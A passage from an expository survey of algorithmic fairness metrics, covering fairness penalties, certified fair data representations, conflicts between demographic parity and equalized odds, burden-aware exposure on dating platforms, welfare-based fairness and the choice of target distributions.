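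All the penalties reduced the parity gap, but every one except Cauchy–Schwarz widened the gap between qualified men and women. The same happened for gender on a census income dataset, but not for race on either dataset. A developer who cares about equal opportunity should measure it separately. The comparison did not include FERMI, so it doesn't show whether Cauchy–Schwarz or FERMI is better.

The theoretical case for the new penalty is weaker than these results. Liu and colleagues prove that it never exceeds the Kullback–Leibler divergence when both distributions are Gaussian, and they describe this as a tighter bound. But the inequality only guarantees that the new penalty is small when the Kullback–Leibler divergence is small. A fairness guarantee would require that a small penalty make selection gaps small, which is false in general. Suppose half of the men and half of the women receive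 the same single outcome. The remaining men are spread evenly over 100 other outcomes, and the remaining women over 100 different ones. The total variation distance is 0.50, but the penalty is only 0.02.

The penalty's weight also remains difficult to tune. On Adult, raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 reduced the parity gap from 6.7 to 2.8 points, but raising it to 0.1 made fairness worse.

In *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) change the training data instead of the loss. Their method weights each training example and learns a separate distribution over weights and model parameters for each group, then pulls these distributions towards a common centre using earthmover-type distances, f-divergences or other measures. They report better fairness and accuracy than earlier methods on benchmark datasets. The method needs a small additional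 dataset in which group membership has not influenced the labels, which may be hard to find. Similar parameters also do not guarantee similar outcomes, because even a single model can select two groups at very different rates.

### Data released for unknown later uses

A penalty on one model's outcomes does not constrain another model trained on the same data. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) considers a data producer, such as a credit bureau, that cleans people's records before a bank uses them. A regulator checks the cleaned data. The producer does not need to know what the bank wants to predict, and the bank can concentrate on accuracy.

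The regulator can measure how much the cleaned data reveal by asking how well anyone could guess a person's group from them. Balanced error is the average of a guesser's error rates in the two groups. Suppose a guesser answers "group 1" for records in a set R and "group 2" for all others. If p(R) and q(R) are the shares of groups 1 and 2 with records in R, then

balanced error = ½(1 − p(R)) + ½q(R) = ½(1 − (p(R) − q(R))).

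The best guesser chooses R to make p(R) − q(R) as large as possible, and the largest possible value is the total variation distance d. Guessing partly at random only averages over such sets and cannot do better. So

lowest balanced error = (1 − d)/2, and d = 1 − 2 × lowest balanced error.

If the best possible guesser has a balanced error of 45%, d is 0.10. Because processing cannot increase total variation, no later decision based only on the cleaned data can have a selection gap above 10 percentage points. McNamara and colleagues prove the same limit and show that a bank could reach it by using the best guess as its decision.

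Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of the population, and half of the minority and 5% of the majority have a certain mark in the cleaned data. Most people with the mark still belong to the majority, so guessing "majority" for everyone is the most accurate strategy. Its error rate is 5%, the same as without any data. But guessing "minority" for everyone with the mark and "majority" for everyone else has a balanced error of 27.5%, so d is 0.45.

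### Why one failed guesser proves nothing

A weak guesser, like an imperfect adversary, gives too low an estimate of d. Suppose the cleaned record contains two digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both groups. The digits always match for men and always differ for women. A guesser that uses only one digit is wrong half the time, which suggests that d is 0. But d is actually 1, because a guesser that compares the two digits is never wrong.

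McNamara and colleagues point out that a bank interested only in accuracy may have an incentive to test with a weak guesser, because this makes the data look fair.

A certificate has to cover every possible guesser. This is easiest if the producer releases little information. If the producer sorts people into ten categories and releases only the category, the regulator can calculate d directly as half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' shares in each category. With 10,000 people from each group, the average sampling error in d is at most about 0.03. If there were millions of possible records, most would appear in the sample once or not at all, and this method would fail.

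McNamara and colleagues offer another certificate, based on conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain a person's group remains after someone sees the cleaned record. For two groups of equal size, complete uncertainty is 1 bit. If 0.99 bits remain, their theorem limits every selection gap to about 0.12. The theorem is much weaker for groups of unequal size. When one group makes up 5% of the population, the limit is 0.95 even if the cleaned data contain no information about group. The remaining uncertainty must also be estimated from a sample, so a regulator should require a margin for error.

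Neither certificate ensures that the ratio between selection rates is close to 1, because a small difference can still be a large ratio when few people are selected. McNamara and colleagues control the ratio by limiting how confidently anyone could infer a person's group from a single record. If the two groups are equal in size, every later decision meets the four-fifths rule as long as the probability of belonging to either group, given any record, is at most 55.6%.

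Cleaning can also make similar people look different. McNamara and colleagues prove that this effect is small if the cleaned records stay close to the originals. Suppose a rule satisfies the similarity condition on the original data, and cleaning moves 99% of people's records by at most ε. If the bank applies the same rule to the cleaned data, at most 2% of random pairs of people violate the condition by more than 2ε.

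All these certificates assume that the bank has no other information about applicants and that the population stays the same. A bank that adds its own customer records could recover the information that the cleaning removed. Baharlouei and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Lechner and others that fair representations are nearly impossible to guarantee when the population changes, even for demographic parity. A regulator would therefore need to repeat the check whenever the data go to a bank with different customers.

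## Equal selection with unequal errors or harm

When two groups have the same selection distribution, every distance between their distributions is zero. But the system may still make more mistakes about qualified people in one group, and the people it selects may not benefit from selection or even want it.

### Equal selection, unequal errors

Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from group A, of whom 50 are qualified, and 100 from group B, of whom 30 are qualified. The employer ranks each group perfectly, with every qualified person above every unqualified one, and selects the top 40 from each:

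| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants selected | 40% | 40% |
| Share of the qualified selected | 80% | 100% |
| Share of the unqualified selected | 0% | 14% |
| Share of selected people who are qualified | 100% | 75% |

The employer rejects ten qualified people in group A and selects ten unqualified people in group B. Unlike the firms that Hardt and colleagues warned about, this employer chooses carefully in both groups, so the unequal errors come entirely from the difference in base rates.

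Selecting two groups at the same rate makes some errors unavoidable if their base rates differ. If a group's selection rate is s and its base rate is p, at least a share |s − p| of the decisions about that group must be wrong, because the employer selects too many or too few people. With equal selection rates, the two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least the difference between their base rates. In the example, the base rates differ by 20 percentage points and each group has an error rate of 10%, so the sum equals this minimum.

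### Equal errors, unequal selection

The conflict also runs the other way. Let T be the selection rate among qualified people (the true-positive rate) and F the rate among unqualified people (the false-positive rate). Under equalized odds, T and F are the same in both groups. A group with base rate p then has the selection rate

pT + (1 − p)F = F + p(T − F).

Subtracting group B's rate from group A's gives

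selection gap = (T − F)(p_A − p_B).

If the employer selects 90% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified, the selection rates are 50% and 34%. The gap is 16 percentage points, which is the 20-point gap in base rates multiplied by 0.8, the difference between 90% and 10%. If the employer selected all of the qualified and none of the unqualified, the gap would be the full 20 points. The better the employer distinguishes qualified from unqualified people, the more of the base-rate gap appears in the selection rates.

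The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or T = F, which means that qualification has no effect on selection. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, illustrate this with a bank that decides which mortgage applications to examine further. Of 6,000 experienced workers, 2,000 would repay on time, compared with 200 of 2,000 young workers. In this table, the figure for experienced workers always comes first:

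| Option | Selected overall | Selected among those who would repay | Selected among those who would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| B | 43%, 34% | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% |
| C | 30%, 30% | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% |
| D | 35%, 35% | 45%, 80% | 30%, 30% |

Option A satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, but it is no more accurate than a lottery. Option B satisfies equalized odds, but its impact ratio of 0.78 would fail the four-fifths rule. Options C and D each equalise the overall selection rate and one of the two conditional rates, but leave the other unequal.

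Accepting small gaps softens the conflict but does not remove it. Let t and f be the amounts by which group A's true-positive and false-positive rates exceed group B's rates, T_B and F_B. Then

r_A − r_B = (p_A − p_B)(T_B − F_B) + p_A t + (1 − p_A)f,

where r_A and r_B are the selection rates. The last two terms are a weighted average of t and f, so their sum cannot be larger in size than the equalized-odds gap. Therefore

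selection gap + equalized-odds gap ≥ |p_A − p_B| × |T_B − F_B|.

If a regulator limits both gaps to 5 points and the base rates are 50% and 30%, T_B − F_B can be at most 0.10/0.20 = 0.50. To select 70% of group B's qualified applicants, for example, the employer would also have to select at least 20% of the group's unqualified applicants.

Predictive parity, which requires that the same share of the people selected from each group be qualified, creates another conflict. In option B, 54% of the selected experienced workers would repay, but only 21% of the selected young workers would. Bargh and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates US defendants' risk of reoffending. Its designers aimed for predictive parity, but critics found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often and white defendants as low-risk more often.

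When base rates differ and the system selects at least some qualified people, the criteria combine as follows:

| Criteria | Can both hold? |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity and equal opportunity | Yes, with unequal false-positive rates |
| Demographic parity and predictive parity | Yes, with unequal true-positive rates |
| Equal opportunity and predictive parity | Yes, but with unequal false-positive rates unless there are no false positives |
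| Demographic parity and equalized odds | Only if qualification does not affect selection |
| Equalized odds and predictive parity | Only if there are no false positives |

Auditors often check demographic parity because they don't know who is qualified. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends comparing a group's share of the people an authority selects for investigation with its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues prove that these shares are equal exactly when demographic parity holds. A system can therefore pass this test even if its error rates differ between groups, or fail it even if they are equal. Bargh and colleagues advise auditors to estimate the base rates before interpreting the result.

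### Attention that people do not want

*Signed Exposure* (Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues, 2026) studies software agents that start conversations on a user's behalf, for example on a dating platform. Metrics for rankings usually treat attention as a benefit, but contact from these agents benefits people who welcome it and burdens people who don't.

Each user has a willingness between 0 and 1, which is the probability that a contact is welcome. The platform contacts a share q of all users. A group's exposure is the share of its members whom the platform contacts. Its burden is the expected share of its members who receive an unwanted contact:

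burden = exposure × (1 − average willingness of the members contacted).

Exposure parity means equal exposure in both groups, and burden parity means equal burden.

Suppose the platform contacts the 100 most willing of 1,000 women and the 100 most willing of 1,000 men. The average willingness is 0.70 among the selected women and 0.80 among the selected men. Exposure is equal, but on average 30 women and 20 men receive an unwanted contact. Suppose also that the ten least willing of the selected women each have a willingness of 0.4, and the next ten men each have a willingness of 0.6. If the platform contacts those men instead of those women, each group receives 24 unwanted contacts on average. Burden is then equal, but exposure is 9% for women and 11% for men.

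Leshchikova and colleagues prove that this conflict is general when the platform contacts the most willing members of each group. Let m_A(q) and m_B(q) be the average willingness among the most willing share q of each group. Under exposure parity, the burdens are q(1 − m_A(q)) and q(1 − m_B(q)), so both parities hold only if m_A(q) = m_B(q). If group A is less willing, the platform must contact a smaller share of it to achieve burden parity, because every contact adds to the burden. A similar conflict arises if the groups are equally willing but an unwanted contact does more harm in one.

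A platform could equalise both exposure and burden by contacting 100 men with an average willingness of 0.70 instead of the most willing men. This is levelling down, because men would receive more unwanted contacts and no woman would receive fewer.

Whether a distance detects the problem depends on what the auditor records. In the example with 100 contacts per group, the total variation distance is zero if the outcome is only whether a person was contacted. If the outcome also includes whether the contact was welcome, it is 0.01, and the ratio distance is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, because women receive 1.5 times as many unwanted contacts as men.

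### Results from a dating platform

Leshchikova and colleagues estimated willingness from a survey of 2,499 active users of a dating platform. Women's average score was 0.30 standard deviations below men's. The table gives women's exposure and burden relative to men's:

| Share of users contacted | Exposure with no fairness rule | Exposure at burden parity | Burden at exposure parity | Welcome contacts lost at exposure parity |
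|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.70 | 1.69 | 2.3% |
| 25% | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.29 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 0.2% |

Exposure parity thus reduces welcome contacts by only 0.2–2.3%. The loss is small because the platform replaces the least willing men on its list with women just below the cut-off, who are only slightly less willing. Burden parity reduces welcome contacts even less, since it requires a smaller change. In a wider test, with contact rates from 2% to 40%, exposure parity reduced welcome contacts by 0.3–3.7%. At a contact rate of 2%, it also gave women 2.11 times men's burden.

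With no fairness rule, the platform applies the same willingness cut-off to everybody, so it treats equally willing people alike. At a contact rate of 10%, the appropriate ratio of women's exposure to men's is therefore 0.54 if equally willing people should have the same chance of exposure, 0.70 if burdens should be equal, and 1 if exposure should be equal. Efficiency gives little reason to choose one of these ratios over another.

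Errors in the willingness scores can make exposure look fairer than it is. If women's scores are noisier, more women exceed the cut-off by chance. In a simulation with a contact rate of 10%, doubling the noise in women's scores raised their exposure from 0.62 to 0.90 times men's, but also raised their burden from 0.73 to 1.61 times men's. The survey scores were about equally precise for men and women, so unequal noise probably did not affect the results in the table.

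A platform that doesn't know users' willingness can learn it from their responses. In simulations of 250 rounds, a method that estimated the burden-parity point as it learned ended with a burden ratio of 1.03. Its total shortfall from the best possible result was only 2.3% larger than that of a method without a fairness rule.

The survey measured what people said they would accept on one platform, not how they responded to real contacts. Leshchikova and colleagues do not recommend one parity over the other, but they insist that a platform respect opt-outs before optimising anything.

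Equal exposure can also be harmful because of an advert's content. *Beyond Distributive Justice* (Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Volkswagen advert that the UK regulator banned for gender stereotypes. Showing it equally to men and women would not have removed the stereotype. Too little exposure can also do harm. Campaigns about Alzheimer's disease often target older people, so a younger person with early symptoms may not recognise them. In the paper's simulations, maximising economic utility alone under-served the disadvantaged group. When withholding adverts was very harmful, parity constraints reduced the harm at a modest cost. Without those constraints, giving that harm a large weight concentrated the adverts on the disadvantaged group.

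### The case for equal selection

Demographic parity is easiest to defend when the data on qualifications reflect past injustice. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, distinguish a person's potential at birth, the abilities the person develops and the record of those abilities. Measurement bias distorts the record, while "life's bias", such as unequal schools, affects how far people develop their potential. In one example, women have worse repayment records than men. If lenders gave men more time to pay, the records are biased. If women find repayment harder because they are more often single parents, the records may be accurate but still reflect an unjust society. The women are not responsible for the difference in either case.

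Biased records can make the disadvantaged group look favoured. Suppose that half of each group in the opening example is qualified, but the records wrongly list 20 of group B's 50 qualified applicants as unqualified. An employer who selects exactly the people recorded as qualified satisfies equalized odds according to the records, but selects all of group A's qualified applicants and only 60% of group B's. If the employer instead selects 40 people from each group, then according to the records, qualified applicants in group B have the better chance, 100% against 80%. Their real chance is about 66%, assuming the employer chooses the last ten at random from those recorded as unqualified. Equal selection narrows the real gap from 40 points to 14, but the 20 misrecorded applicants are still ranked with the unqualified ones.

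Defenders of equal treatment for the equally qualified reply that past injustice does not always justify equal selection now. Hertweck and colleagues give a supporting example. Poverty caused by discrimination forces one group to live near factories whose pollution causes a severe disorder before birth. A prenatal therapy prevents the disorder but causes migraines, and a perfect test identifies who needs it. The group near the factories needs the therapy more often, so equal treatment rates would benefit nobody, because they would mean treating children who don't need it or leaving some who do untreated.

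But equal selection can also be right without any past injustice. In another example from Hertweck and colleagues, drones rescue people from a flood. Most of one group lives in a dense city and most of the other in the suburbs, where each flight saves fewer people. Maximising the number of lives saved gives city residents ten times the chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues argue for a compromise between saving the most people and giving both groups similar chances, because everyone needs rescue equally. Whether equal selection is right therefore depends on what selection does for people, as well as on what caused the difference between the groups.

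### The case for equal treatment of the equally qualified

Equal opportunity and equalized odds protect the ten qualified people in group A whom the employer in the opening example rejected. These criteria are most convincing when qualification is a fact that the system did not help create. Loan repayment comes closer to this than a manager's past hiring decision. Bargh and colleagues make the same distinction and urge caution with error-based criteria when past human decisions provide the labels.

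Supporters of demographic parity reply that even repayment records are incomplete, because a bank learns only whether the people it lent to repaid. Equalized odds also preserves most of an existing inequality if the system is accurate. In the example where T − F was 0.8, a 20-point difference in base rates became a 16-point difference in selection rates.

Criteria that apply only to qualified people also have a practical drawback, because they need reliable data about smaller groups. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* considers audits that use synthetic data in place of real people. If the total variation distance between the synthetic and real populations is at most τ, the overall selection rate differs by at most τ. But for a subgroup that makes up a share β of the synthetic population, the selection rate can differ by up to 2τ/(β − τ). With τ = 0.01, the overall rate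 is accurate to within 1 percentage point, but the rate for a subgroup of 5% can be off by up to 50 points.

These objections are stronger reasons to get better data than to stop considering qualification. When an auditor has reason to think the records understate one group's qualifications, equal error rates on those records are weak evidence of fairness.

### The case for comparing welfare

Equal selection and equal errors both compare decisions without measuring how those decisions affect people. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) shows that tightening a parity constraint can make both groups worse off. Always preferring the classifier with the smaller gap can therefore violate the Pareto principle, under which a change that benefits some people and harms nobody is an improvement.

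*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) describes a cancer drug that cures patients but gives some of them severe side effects. An untreated patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 healthy years. A treated patient loses nothing without side effects and 0.8 years with them. Treatment is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%, and the hospital treats only patients above this cut-off. Minority patients are more likely to have side effects because the clinical trials did not represent them well, so the hospital treats them less often.

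To equalise treatment rates, the hospital might treat a minority patient with a 30% chance of avoiding side effects, raising their expected loss from 0.40 to 0.56 years. It might also refuse to treat a majority patient with a 70% chance, raising theirs from 0.24 to 0.40 years. These decisions would close the treatment gap but leave both groups worse off.

Baumann and colleagues propose building a fairness metric from four choices: how much each outcome helps or harms people, which groups to compare, who has a claim to the benefit, and which distribution is just. The usual criteria make these choices implicitly. Demographic parity assumes that selection is worth the same to everybody and that everybody has an equal claim to it. Equal opportunity in lending assumes that only people who would repay have a claim, so it ignores how a loan affects someone who defaults. Both assume that a just distribution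 is an equal one.

Other theories of justice can lead to different choices. Suppose a lender can choose between three policies with these average benefits:

| Policy | Better-off group | Worse-off group | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Egalitarian: smallest gap |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Maximin: most benefit for the worse-off group |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.48 | Prioritarian: largest total when the worse-off group counts double |

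A sufficientarian rule requires only that every group reach a minimum. If the minimum is 0.47, policies 2 and 3 pass. Baumann and colleagues also suggest requiring equality only if no group ends up worse off than it would be without a fairness rule, which prevents levelling down.

Critics of welfare-based metrics can reply that an auditor can count selections but has to estimate benefits, and the result can depend on those estimates. In the cancer example, if side effects took away 0.5 years instead of 0.8, treatment would be worthwhile for anyone with more than a 20% chance of avoiding them. Treating more minority patients would then help many of those patients.

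Maximin is also hard to audit. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, point out that anyone can check from the actual results whether outcomes are equal or meet a minimum, but maximin requires a comparison with every other feasible policy. A lender could claim that no better policy exists, and outsiders would struggle to disprove it.

Selection rates are a reasonable proxy for welfare when selection is clearly beneficial and worth about the same to everyone, as with most job interviews, but a poor one when people are selected for medical treatment, loans or unsolicited messages.

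### Choosing a distance and a target

Hertweck and colleagues (2024) also question whether a group metric measures justice at all. Most theories of distributive justice concern what each individual should receive. Real systems never achieve this ideal exactly, so group metrics are better understood as testing whether the shortfalls affect some groups more than others. Suppose every qualified applicant should get an interview, and an employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. The injustice is greater if the employer rejects 18% of qualified women and 2% of qualified men than if both rates are 10%, but equal rates do not mean that the ideal has been met.

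On this view, choosing a distance means deciding how to weigh these departures. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* notes that two systems can have the same difference or ratio between selection rates but different total variation distances from the nearest distribution satisfying demographic parity. One reason is group size. If selection rates differ by 10 points, an employer can reach parity by changing 5% of all decisions when the groups are equal in size, but only 1% when one group makes up a tenth of applicants. Someone who cares about the effort of correction might prefer the total variation distance, but anyone concerned with an individual's chances should prefer the difference or the ratio, because a person is no less disadvantaged for being in a small group.

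An auditor also needs a target distribution when comparing a system's output with a standard instead of comparing two groups. *Who Should Be Generated?* asked six language models 30 times each to invent a US chief executive. Between 77% and 100% of the characters were women, depending on the model. Women make up 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of the population. For the model with 77% women, the total variation distance is 0.44 from the workforce target and 0.27 from the population target.

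The researchers argue that an auditor must justify the target by stating what the system distributes and for what use, whose representation counts, how much weight each person gets, and which data measure the result. For fictional characters in a contemporary setting, they choose the population of the place named in the prompt and give every resident equal weight. They reject the current workforce as a default because it reflects unequal education, barriers to promotion and discrimination. This objection resembles the one to biased qualification records. They accept the workforce's actual composition as the target if the user states that the purpose is a realistic simulation of today's workforce.

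Another possible target gives every category the same share, which makes small groups more visible. However, the result depends on how the auditor draws the categories. If a survey has the categories "Christian" and "other", each gets 50%, but splitting "other" into three reduces the Christian share to 25%.

The choice of target can change individual scores substantially. The researchers compared characters from 12 places and six roles with population targets for race, religion and sexual orientation, on a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the largest possible divergence. Replacing the population targets with equal shares changed individual scores by 0.28 to 0.36 on average, depending on the model. The overall averages changed much less, for example from 0.561 to 0.493 for GPT-5.6, because some scores rose while others fell.

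The researchers note that, even with a well-chosen target, inferring unfairness from a distance requires two further assumptions. The first is that unfairness in this setting consists of departing from the right target, and the second is that the target used is close enough to the right one. A larger sample reduces the random error in a score, but it cannot support either assumption.
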